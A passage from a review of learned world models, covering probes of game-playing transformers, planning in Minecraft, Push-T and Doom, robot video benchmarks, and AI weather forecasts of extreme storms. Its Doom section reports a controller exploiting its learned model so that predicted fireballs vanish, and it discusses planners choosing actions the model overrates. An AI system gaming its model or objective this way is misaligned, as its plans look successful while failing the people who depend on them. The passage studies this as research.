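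The Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale from 0 (no relation to the board) to 1 (a perfect relation). It tended to mix up boards that allow the same next moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves. Training had preserved the information needed for the training task, as it did in MuZero's hidden state.

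The scores do not fully measure what training achieved. A transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84, as good as or better than the trained network. Yet after fine-tuning, the trained network was right 96% of the time at saying which player had more pieces on the board, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Learning to predict moves had clearly helped with a question about the board, but the probe did not detect this benefit.

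Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller version of the force task on three language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the rest. To do this, it only had to notice that the values fall with the square of the distance from the sun. Most of the predictions were poor. There were only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. (GPT-4, the best-known language model in the 2024 study, solved every seating puzzle but scored 21% on compression. It is older still.)

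### A reply: from Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of its design. The paper adds three assumptions to that design, none of them about gravity.

The first assumption is that nearby places are similar. The 2025 network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as two random words. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the network's embeddings gave only a blurred version of the coordinates, so that a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. The network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance when it couldn't recover distances.

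Fewer intervals help. In experiments with a simple oscillation, the error in the learned coordinates was roughly proportional to

V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the amount of data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. The other solution is to feed in the coordinates as plain numbers.

When networks used plain numbers, small errors grew from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The second assumption is therefore that the inputs may be slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, and the network learned to correct for it. With the best amount of noise, networks that used plain numbers predicted better than those that used tokens, whatever the amount of training data.

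These two changes produced good orbits, but a network that could use the last 100 positions had in effect learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's law of force. Probes found that it encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. The third assumption is that only the recent past matters. When the researchers restricted the network to the last two positions, probes could recover the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect, up from 0.9) and the ellipse less well.

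A little arithmetic explains why this works. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network with 100 positions can extend the curve of past positions, but a network with only two needs the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force.

The reply explains a good deal about the failure but doesn't overturn the 2025 result. The reply's task is easier, because all the suns have the same mass and each has a single planet. Its evidence for Newton is that a probe can read the force, whereas the 2025 network had to predict forces for new cases after fine-tuning. The researchers also chose the restriction to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two, so the restriction is less general than it sounds.

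Liu and colleagues' most useful finding for anyone who wants to act on such a model is that the Keplerian network predicted long orbits more accurately than the Newtonian one. A developer who chose between the two by prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents the force less well. When a spacecraft fires its engine, its old ellipse no longer applies, but the law of gravity still does. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would predict such unfamiliar cases better, but they did not test this.

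### Searching for the moves that break a chess model

A deliberate search for weaknesses is harsher than the detour test, which replaces moves with random ones or with those to which the network gives the lowest probability. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks on six collections of games and had several programs play against them. The strongest opponent picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. This test needs no threshold like the 1% in the compression test, since one illegal reply proves that the network has not fully learned the rules.

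None of the 24 networks passed. Those trained on the largest collections made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games, but the strongest opponent forced an error from most networks in nearly every game. The network trained to predict the next move in 10 million random games had a failure rate of 97%. Fewer than half of those failures were illegal moves. In the rest, the network wrongly predicted that the game was over, which is a less striking mistake about the rules.

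Random data had a different effect in chess than in Othello and the taxi study. A network trained on 16 million human games failed in only about 39% of games that began with openings from its training data, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves, 30 by each side. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had looked sound because its moves led towards familiar positions. That seems right, but even 86% is lower than the 97% for the network trained on random games, so random data are not better by every measure. The tests differ in that a network passes the chess test if its most probable move is always legal, while the compression test covers every move to which the network gives a probability above 1%.

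More data made the networks harder to break in every version. Training on the full set of legal moves at each step, instead of the one move played, delayed failures but did not prevent them. With the 10 million random games, the average game against the strongest opponent lasted 81 moves instead of 52. Many networks trained this way also became unreliable after about 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, even though the rules of chess do not change at that point.

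Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether a correct internal board leads to legal moves. They trained some networks to report the board and predict moves at the same time. With enough games, the reported board was almost always right, but the networks made illegal moves about as often as before. Many of these moves were illegal even on the board the networks reported. The researchers infer that the board has little influence on the choice of move.

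The chess evidence covers only the network's last layer, where most of the calculation is already finished, so earlier layers may have used the internal board. The earlier Othello experiment is better evidence on whether a network uses its internal board, because it tested the board's effect directly. Still, the chess result is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that a network uses the information the probe can read.

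### Which reading fits the evidence

One interpretation of these experiments is that networks trained on prediction learn a collection of shortcuts rather than the rules. Vafa and colleagues lean towards this interpretation when they describe their networks as behaving as if they had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. The other interpretation, closer to Liu and colleagues' view, is that a network can learn the rules from prediction if it has the right data and design.

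The second fits better, because the synthetic-game Othello network passed nearly every test after learning only to predict moves, so no general obstacle can explain the other failures. But the condition about data and design matters most, and people who build systems for recommending actions often can't meet it. Their records come from drivers who mostly took sensible routes and doctors who mostly chose sensible drugs, so the data resemble shortest paths and championship games more than random walks. A hospital can't fill the gaps by prescribing at random for 91 million patients. Its engineers also don't know how much of a patient's past matters, whereas physicists know that two positions are enough for an orbit.

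The theorems of Richens and colleagues are consistent with these results because they apply to agents that can reach a wide range of goals or handle many changes, and the shortest-path network couldn't handle one wrong turn.

A faulty map can still lead to good advice. On ordinary trips, the shortest-path network recommended the best possible route 97% of the time. The fault mattered only when the car left the recommended route, so a driver's regret would depend on how often that happens. None of these experiments involved a planner, so they don't show how often such faults lead to model exploitation.

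## Experiments on planning with learned models

Researchers test how well learned models support decisions by giving one to a planner or a policy and counting how often the system reaches its goal. Most of these tests take place in video games, simulators and robot laboratories, where failures do little harm and researchers can repeat an attempt hundreds of times. Planning with learned models succeeds in many of these tests, but the success rate often drops sharply when situations differ from the training data or when the system cannot try out its own actions while it learns.

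### What works

A system learns *online* if it acts in the environment during training. DreamerV3 plays a game, adds the results to its data, improves its world model and policy, and plays again. Hafner and colleagues report that, with the same settings throughout, it learned more than 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. Collecting diamonds takes a long series of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which puts a transformer into the same system, notes that DreamerV3 succeeds only occasionally.

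A system learns *offline* if it learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Dreamer 4 learned this way from 2,541 hours of Minecraft video and trained its policy only inside the world model. When Hafner and colleagues ran the policy in the real game, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so the policy found diamonds in about one in forty of the episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe.

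V-JEPA 2's planner also learned offline, using less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and it put a cup in the right place in 80% of attempts in unfamiliar laboratories. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared several other offline systems on two simulated tasks. The tasks were to push a T-shaped block to a target position (Push-T) and to move a cube with a robot arm.

| Success rate | Push-T | Cube |
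|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation policy | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |

The first three methods plan with latent-state models. LeWorldModel and PLDM are JEPAs that learn their own encoders, while DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder pretrained on a large collection of images. Each percentage comes from 50 attempts, so the gap between 94% and 92% is a single attempt. On Push-T, the two best planners clearly beat the imitation policy, which learned from the same expert recordings. On the cube task, the imitation policy beat two of the three planners.

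TD-MPC2 also plans with a latent-state model, but it relies on predicted rewards and values. Maes and colleagues suspect that it failed because it chose actions unlike any in the recordings, and its predictions for those actions were wrong. They found that its policy soon led to latent states outside those covered by the training data, while the expert's actions did not. When TD-MPC2 learned online on a different set of control tasks, it did about as well as a standard method without a world model.

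A plausible reason for the difference is that an online system soon tries any action it overrates and adds the bad result to its data, while an offline system gets no such correction. The two tests used different tasks, so they don't prove this explanation, but it is consistent with an older experiment in which researchers saw a policy exploit its model's errors.

### The fireballs that never came

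Ha and Schmidhuber ran that experiment in 2018 with a scenario from the video game Doom. The player moves along one side of a room and dodges fireballs from monsters on the other side. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved when the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. Their model compressed each frame to 64 numbers, then predicted the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 weights then learned to survive as long as possible by practicing only in the model's predicted version of the game.

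In early attempts, the controller found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, stopped the predicted monsters from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that would steer the predictions.

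To make the model harder to exploit, the researchers made its predictions more random. The model gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and the program draws one using a setting called the *temperature*. At a low temperature it almost always draws the most probable frame, and raising the temperature makes it draw improbable ones more often. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. In the table, the number after ± is the spread between games.

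| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller had a nearly perfect score in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it scored 1,092 in the real game, compared with 820 for the best entry on the public leaderboard. At 1.30, the predicted game was so difficult that the controller learned less, though its results varied less from game to game.

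At a temperature of 0.10, the predicted monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the model never switches to the less probable future in which a fireball appears. The model therefore overrates every policy, and the controller has no reason to learn to dodge. The trick from the early attempts is a better example of model exploitation, because there the controller chose particular movements that the model was wrong about. People often read the 0.10 result as exploitation too, but it is not a clear case. More randomness helps with both problems, since it brings the fireballs back and makes any trick less reliable.

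Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing the finished controllers in the real game, because the controller that scored highest in the model had the worst real result. A hospital could not choose the settings for a treatment policy by testing each finished policy on patients.

### Why later methods use short rollouts

A game in Ha and Schmidhuber's model could last 2,100 predicted steps, while DreamerV3's rollouts last 16. Rollouts became shorter partly because errors accumulate. If the error is limited to 0.01 per step, as for the 20-minute drive, the predicted total reward can be off by up to 2% of the largest possible total after 5 steps, 7.5% after 16 and almost 25% after 50.

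Another reason is that a short rollout can start from a recorded situation, where the model is usually most accurate. The policy then has only a few steps in which it could reach situations that the model gets wrong. Ten 5-step rollouts from ten recorded moments give as many predicted steps as one 50-step rollout but stay much closer to the data.

The model can also predict several steps at a time. The planners on Push-T looked 25 game steps ahead with five predictions, each covering five steps. With fewer predictions, errors have fewer chances to carry over from one to the next, although each prediction has to cover more movement.

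Even with short rollouts, a planner can still exploit the model's errors by choosing an action whose first predicted result is wrong. TD-MPC2 used the same short plans as the other systems on Push-T and still failed in 88% of attempts. A short rollout also makes the system depend more on its estimate of what happens afterwards. In tests by Alrasheed and colleagues, a planner with five-step rollouts did badly on distant targets even with a perfect simulator. The best rollout length therefore depends on how quickly the model's errors grow and how good the estimate at the end of the rollout is.

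### Prediction error and success on the same task

Developers usually choose between models by comparing prediction errors, so it matters whether a lower error means more successful plans. Maes and colleagues tested this on Push-T in four settings, each less familiar than the one before:

- starts and goals from the expert recordings used in training
- starts and goals from other expert recordings
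- starts and goals from recordings of random movements
- random movements again, with changed colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds

The experiments included 256 trajectories in each setting. The start and goal came from the same recording, 25 steps apart, and the planner had 50 steps to reach the goal. Every goal was reachable, so any failure had to come from the model or the planner.

Prediction errors rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both LeWorldModel and PLDM. This matches the theoretical examples in which large errors are harmless and small ones are harmful. On Push-T, a small error in predicting when the pusher touches the block can ruin a plan.

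Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the error, are the main cause of failure. Their data support a more limited conclusion. Errors were higher and success was lower in unfamiliar settings, so a developer can still use a rise in the average error as a sign that conditions have changed, but it is little help in predicting which plan will fail.

Another test varied one feature of the task at a time. All starts and goals came from random movements, which had already reduced LeWorldModel's success from 94% to 51%.

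| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Pusher colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Pusher shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The colour changes are the most telling because they don't affect how the block moves when pushed, whereas a new size or shape can. Yet a new background colour reduced the success of two models from 51% to 6%. LeWorldModel still did well with pale backgrounds and with green, the usual colour of the target, but failed with strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues suggest that it had learned to rely on particular contrasts between object and background.

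DINO-WM's success rate fell only slightly when the colours of the objects changed. This may be because its image encoder was trained on many kinds of pictures, but the success rate was already so low that it could not fall much further. Some of the researchers also developed LeWorldModel, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its weaknesses.

The changes in this test were mild by everyday standards. A tablecloth in a new colour would not confuse a person pushing a block across a table. But these are small models trained on one task, so the results don't show that a model trained on millions of varied videos would fail in the same way.

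### Comparing predicted video with real robots

Larger video models are trained on far more colours and backgrounds, and their predictions often look convincing. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these predictions are also correct. The researchers recorded people's hands and two kinds of robot picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water, and opening and closing drawers. Each model received the first image and the full list of recorded movements, and generated a video of what would happen. The researchers then compared this video with the real one.

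Most episodes lasted about two minutes and contained several attempts, about 40% of which failed. The failures are important because a model trained mainly on successful recordings can score well by always predicting success. In one example, the real gripper closed without catching the fruit, but the generated video showed the fruit in the gripper. A planner using that model would have recommended the movement. Duan and colleagues do not report how often such false successes occurred. The opposite mistake also occurred when one model left a drawer open that the real robot had closed.

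For the *outcome* score in the table, a model that can interpret images checks whether statements about the real result, such as "the gripper is holding the green cup", are also true of the generated video. The *position* score measures how closely the arm and objects in the video follow their real paths. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the results are for the AgiBot G2 robot.

| | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, whole episode | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, whole episode |
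|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |

Khose, Zhang and colleagues found that no single automatic judge of this kind could reliably tell whether a generated video showed a completed task, and that combining several did not cancel out their biases. Duan and colleagues reduce this unreliability by having the judge check specific facts instead of the whole task. They also had 119 people compare pairs of generated videos with the real ones, and these people agreed with the benchmark's scores in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

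All the models predicted the arm better than the objects. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for the position of the arm and 45 for the objects, and IRASim scored 79 and 29. The list of movements largely determines where the arm goes, but the model has to predict how a towel folds or whether a grip holds. A planner's goal usually depends on the objects.

The decline over whole episodes fits the argument for short rollouts. The models received no new real images for two minutes, so each prediction built on earlier ones. In the first 30 seconds Cosmos 3 was clearly better than IRASim on position, but IRASim was better over the whole episode, so a short test can favour the wrong model for long predictions. The decline matters less for a planner like V-JEPA 2's, which takes a new camera image after every movement, than for training or testing a policy entirely inside the generated video.

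GE-Sim 2.0 was the exception, with the best scores in every column and a much smaller decline. It receives the planned movements as maps drawn onto the image, showing where the gripper should be. Duan and colleagues think this may explain its lead, but note that the models also differ in training and memory. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage on this robot because it had earlier been trained on data from the AgiBot G1, a similar machine from the same company. On YAM, a different robot, its lead in the combined score for the first 30 seconds fell from 20 points to 7. Over whole YAM episodes, its outcome score was 49, behind Cosmos 3 with 63 and IRASim with 53.

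Some of the researchers work for AgiBot and others for NVIDIA, which makes Cosmos 3. They have published the data and evaluation code, so other teams can check the ranking.

These scores probably understate the danger for a planner, because Duan and colleagues fixed the movements in advance rather than choosing them for their predicted results. A planner that compares hundreds of movements tends to pick those that the model overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Reka's *WorldModelGym* comes closer to measuring this effect by testing how much of an agent's real performance remains when the agent sees the world model's predictions instead of the real environment.

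### Physical laws in generated video

A robot in a laboratory is too complicated for researchers to say exactly which physical rule a model has missed. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, therefore used a simulated flat world in which simple shapes move and collide according to the laws of classical mechanics. They trained video generators on clips from this world and had them continue new clips from the first few frames. The tests covered three kinds of conditions:

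- *familiar* conditions, such as speeds and sizes within the range used in training
- *recombined* conditions, in which objects known from training appear together in new combinations
- *new* conditions, such as speeds or sizes outside the training range

The generators' predictions were almost perfect in familiar conditions. In recombined conditions, they improved with more training data and larger models. They failed in new conditions, and larger models and more data of the same kind did not solve the problem.

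The errors suggested that the generators imitated the most similar training clip instead of applying a general law. Colour had the most influence on which clip counted as similar, followed by size, speed and shape. That is a poor order for predicting motion, which depends heavily on speed and not at all on colour. Similarly, a new background colour was enough to make plans fail in the Push-T experiment.

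The flat world is much simpler than real video, so failure there does not prove that a generator trained on the web has learned no physics. But it shows that a convincing continuation of a familiar clip is weak evidence that the generator has learned a general law. The distinction between recombined and new conditions also helps in judging a recommendation. Giving a familiar drug to a patient with an unusual pair of familiar illnesses is a recombination, so more varied data may help a model predict the result. A dose higher than any in the records is a new condition, and more records of ordinary doses may not help the model predict its effect.

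Later tests with real robots separate the three conditions less neatly. In Duan and colleagues' benchmark, the best combined score for the first 30 seconds was 74 for the AgiBot G2, where the models had training data from the same tasks. It was 66 for YAM, where the training data came from other scenes, and 44 for human hands, where the models had no additional training. The scores fell in the expected order, but human hands are also harder to draw and predict than grippers, and some of the models differed between settings.

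Tasks with harder physics were not always harder for the models. The models generally did well at pouring water, although liquids are hard to simulate, and GE-Sim 2.0 did worst at picking up fruit. Duan and colleagues suggest that a cup is a large target, while a small piece of fruit requires precise contact. A one-centimetre error may not affect the pouring but can make a grasp miss.

### What simulators and laboratory robots leave untested

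Few benchmarks test whether better predictions lead to more successful actions. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots and world models. Of these, 113 measure whether a system completes a task, 43 measure only the quality of predictions or generated video, and four turn predictions into actions and measure the result. Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare systems that use a world model with policies that act directly. Jena and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say whether world models make robots better, or at which tasks. Individual comparisons, such as those on Push-T and with V-JEPA 2, cover few tasks, and their results sometimes conflict.

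There is even less evidence about language models that predict the effects of actions. In the tool-use tests by Zhu and colleagues, an agent that always followed such predictions sometimes did much worse than one that worked without them, so good results with robots and games may not carry over to software.

Researchers also choose tasks that they can score. Duan and colleagues chose tasks whose success or failure is plainly visible at the end of each attempt. Maes and colleagues took their goals from recordings, which guaranteed that the planner could reach them. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a treatment worked, and no recording guarantees that an effective treatment exists. Most benchmarks also rely on cameras alone. *WorldArena 2.0* adds touch and some real robots, but most of its testing still takes place in simulation, according to Duan and colleagues.

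A simulator contains only the events its programmers included, and a laboratory robot works in a room its operators have prepared. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that the most important events in physical systems, such as rare faults and safety failures, may never appear in a fixed training set. They may be missing from the test set for the same reason. A success rate also gives every failure the same weight, so a dropped apple counts as much as a crushed hand.

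The robots in these experiments carry out whatever movement the planner selects, whereas a doctor may follow a recommendation for some patients and reject it for others.

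## Tests on new places and unprecedented events

Researchers can score a trained model on real cases that differ from its training data in place, time or severity, even when they can't write the rules of the system, as with the weather or the human body. For example, they can have a model trained on the weather up to 2017 forecast the storms of 2020, or have a network trained on one hospital's X-rays read another's. They then compare the model's answers with the actual weather or the doctors' diagnoses.

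Weather forecasting suits this design best because forecasts can be checked within days. Physics-based models, which use equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, forecast the same events, so researchers can tell whether the network failed or the event was hard to predict by any method. Weather forecasts are also easier to test than medical predictions because an evacuation does not change the storm. If a doctor gives a drug because a model predicts that a patient will get worse, the drug may prevent the decline and make a correct prediction look wrong.

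### What an average score leaves out

Most AI weather models take the state of the whole atmosphere on a grid, often with points about 28 km apart, and predict the state some hours later. They then use each prediction as the input for the next to produce a forecast of ten days or more. They learn mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes from observations and a physics-based model.

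A fair test needs weather from after the training period. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of AI, physics-based and hybrid models from 11 institutions. The comparison uses 2024 because the training data of many AI models run through 2022, with some later additions. The 122 forecasts start three days apart so that they are roughly independent. The drawback of using a single year is that it contains few extreme events.

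Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model predicts those events. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a model can get every one of them wrong and still have an excellent global average score.

High average accuracy does not require correct physics either. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained networks to work out earlier weather from later weather. Their network had useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Such skill into the past should be practically impossible, because running the physical equations backwards makes small errors grow explosively. The researchers attribute the result to training data that leave out small, fast air movements.

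### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

The cleanest test of severity comes from *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. The researchers made existing storms unprecedented for the network by leaving similar ones out of its training data.

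The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that takes little computing power to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm strengthens, so they removed every snapshot with pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which roughly means every snapshot with a storm of Category 3 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a second training set of the same size by removing random snapshots without strong storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with a pressure below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

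In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day. The researchers made 255 forecasts of the storm with networks trained with strong storms and 255 with networks trained without them, starting the five versions of each from 51 slightly different initial states. In almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong storms, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the other networks, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days.

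The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training set, these networks typically predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths found in that set. Nothing in their output indicated a problem. They also matched the fully trained networks on global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the usual tests would not have exposed the fault.

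Two more training sets each left out strong tropical storms from just one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Networks trained on these sets did much better in that region than networks that had seen no strong tropical storms. In the western Pacific, they matched the networks trained on all the data on 3 of 13 storms. Every training set also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the networks forecast strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different process, so their winds and pressures are related differently than in tropical storms.

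Because only the training data differed, the missing storms must have caused the failure. The smaller amount of data can't explain it, since networks trained on data with random gaps did as well as those trained on all of it. But the experiment covers only one early model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail similarly because they learn in the same way, but did not test any of those models.

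### Rain that Dubai had never had

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km wide around the city. The highest value there between 1979 and 2020 was 33 mm. Yet two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead, as Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*.

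The networks could have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they could have learned from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere, which the researchers call *translocation*. The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north, the heaviest of which dropped 126 mm of rain in 12 hours.

To find out, the researchers continued GraphCast's training on altered data. They capped the rain at 30 mm in all similar storms outside the Dubai area and left the local records unchanged. The retrained model predicted only slightly more than 30 mm for the Dubai storm. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed over 72 test forecasts.

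This is good evidence that rain records from elsewhere shape the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that the network can't extrapolate, because the capped records are false. The network learns from them that a storm of this kind brings at most 30 mm, whatever its winds and moisture. A network trained without examples of heavier rain might have predicted more. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by removing snapshots instead of altering them.

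GraphCast also underestimated storms that had precedents. The five heaviest similar events from 2020 to 2023 brought about 90 to 100 mm of rain, but its five-day forecasts peaked between 30 and 60 mm, even though its training data included 126 mm. Part of the reason is that GraphCast was trained on squared errors. A forecast that puts a downpour 50 km from its true position is penalised both where it predicted rain that didn't fall and where it missed rain that did, so training favours moderate rain over a wide area.

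A third model, FuXi, shows how easily this smoothing can be mistaken for a failure to extrapolate. It predicted only about 25 mm of rain five days before the Dubai storm, but 44 mm one day before, well above the local record. The network could predict unprecedented rain, but smoothing had lowered the amounts in its longer forecasts.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

A good result on a single storm may be luck. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every record broken in 2018 and 2020. A record was a temperature or wind speed beyond the highest temperature, lowest temperature or strongest wind at the same grid point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These are far from independent, because one heatwave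 breaks records at many neighbouring points.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model, at most lead times, and all the AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat every AI model at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records. They also underestimated temperatures in heat records and overestimated them in cold records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. The results for 2018 were similar.

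If only record-breaking days were scored, a forecaster who predicted record heat every day would score very well. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases chosen by whether the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record. HRES still performed better.

The choice of cases also puts models that predict an average at a disadvantage. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow's temperature will be either 37 or 41, with equal probability. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39. If the temperature reaches 41 and breaks the record, this forecast is two degrees too low, even though the network was trained to make it. HRES is less affected because it calculates one possible course of the weather instead of an average.

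Averaging probably doesn't fully explain why the AI models fell behind HRES. It should do the least harm at short range, where the weather is least uncertain, but that is where the models fell furthest behind. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that the networks have trouble going beyond their training data.

### Newer models on 178 cyclones

Newer AI models produce an *ensemble*, a set of different possible forecasts, instead of an average, and are trained to get the range of possibilities right. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models (GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN) against IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least hurricane strength. Each model made about 50 forecasts per storm, starting 12 hours or slightly more before the first wind report and running for 15 days.

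For location, the researchers measured how much probability each ensemble placed at the storm's true position.

| Model | Years | Storms scored | Storms located better than by IFS-ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast, operational version | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | about 90% |

The results for strength were worse. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, while the average error of IFS-ENS stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles were also too narrow, so the real wind too often fell outside the range of their forecasts. Someone who relied on such an ensemble to judge the worst case would be overconfident.

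The location scores leave out forecasts in which no matching storm appeared, and the researchers dropped storms for which too few forecasts remained. These exclusions probably don't favour the AI models, because in 2025 a matching storm appeared in 79% of FGN's forecasts and 66% of those from IFS-ENS. A bigger gap is that the test includes only storms that happened, 178 in all, so it can't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

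### Where the weather studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when forecasts of location and strength are considered separately. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone and can be ordinary even when the storm is extreme, so the FourCastNet versions trained without strong cyclones could still predict the paths of Category 5 storms. Across the studies, the AI models tested tend to underestimate the strength of extremes.

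The tests also differ in what was new to the models. The 178 cyclones came from years outside the training data, but that data included many other strong cyclones. Good results on the 178 are evidence that a model works on new storms of a familiar kind. They don't contradict the finding that a network fails on storms stronger than any in its training data.

In the study of records, the AI models lost their usual advantage when the weather became extreme, but in the cyclone study, the advantage of FGN and GenCast over the physics-based ensemble was larger around cyclones than across the globe. The newer training method or the choice of events may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ensemble models have the same weakness on records because they learn from the same history, but they tested none. Scoring FGN on their list of records would resolve much of the disagreement.

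AI models' advantage in predicting storm positions also has exceptions. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 104 Pacific storms by path shape. Pangu-Weather, an AI model, had position errors 13.5% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based model on the 83 ordinary paths, but 9.4% larger on the 14 paths with sudden turns. Rarity alone can't explain this, since Pangu-Weather's errors were 33% smaller on the seven looping paths, which were rarer still. These differences are uncertain because the unusual groups contain so few storms.

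Networks predict cyclone winds that are too weak partly because of their training data. A grid with points 28 km apart can't show the narrow band of strongest wind near a cyclone's centre, so even a network that reproduces the grid perfectly will underestimate the wind speed. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind model that also learned from expert records of nearly 5,000 cyclones, including their observed wind speeds. They report that it predicted strength more accurately than HAFS, the specialised US hurricane model. Its average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. The developers ran this evaluation themselves, with staff of the US National Hurricane Center and the UK Met Office. They retrained the model before each test year on all earlier years, so the result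 doesn't show how well it would predict storms stronger than any in the records.

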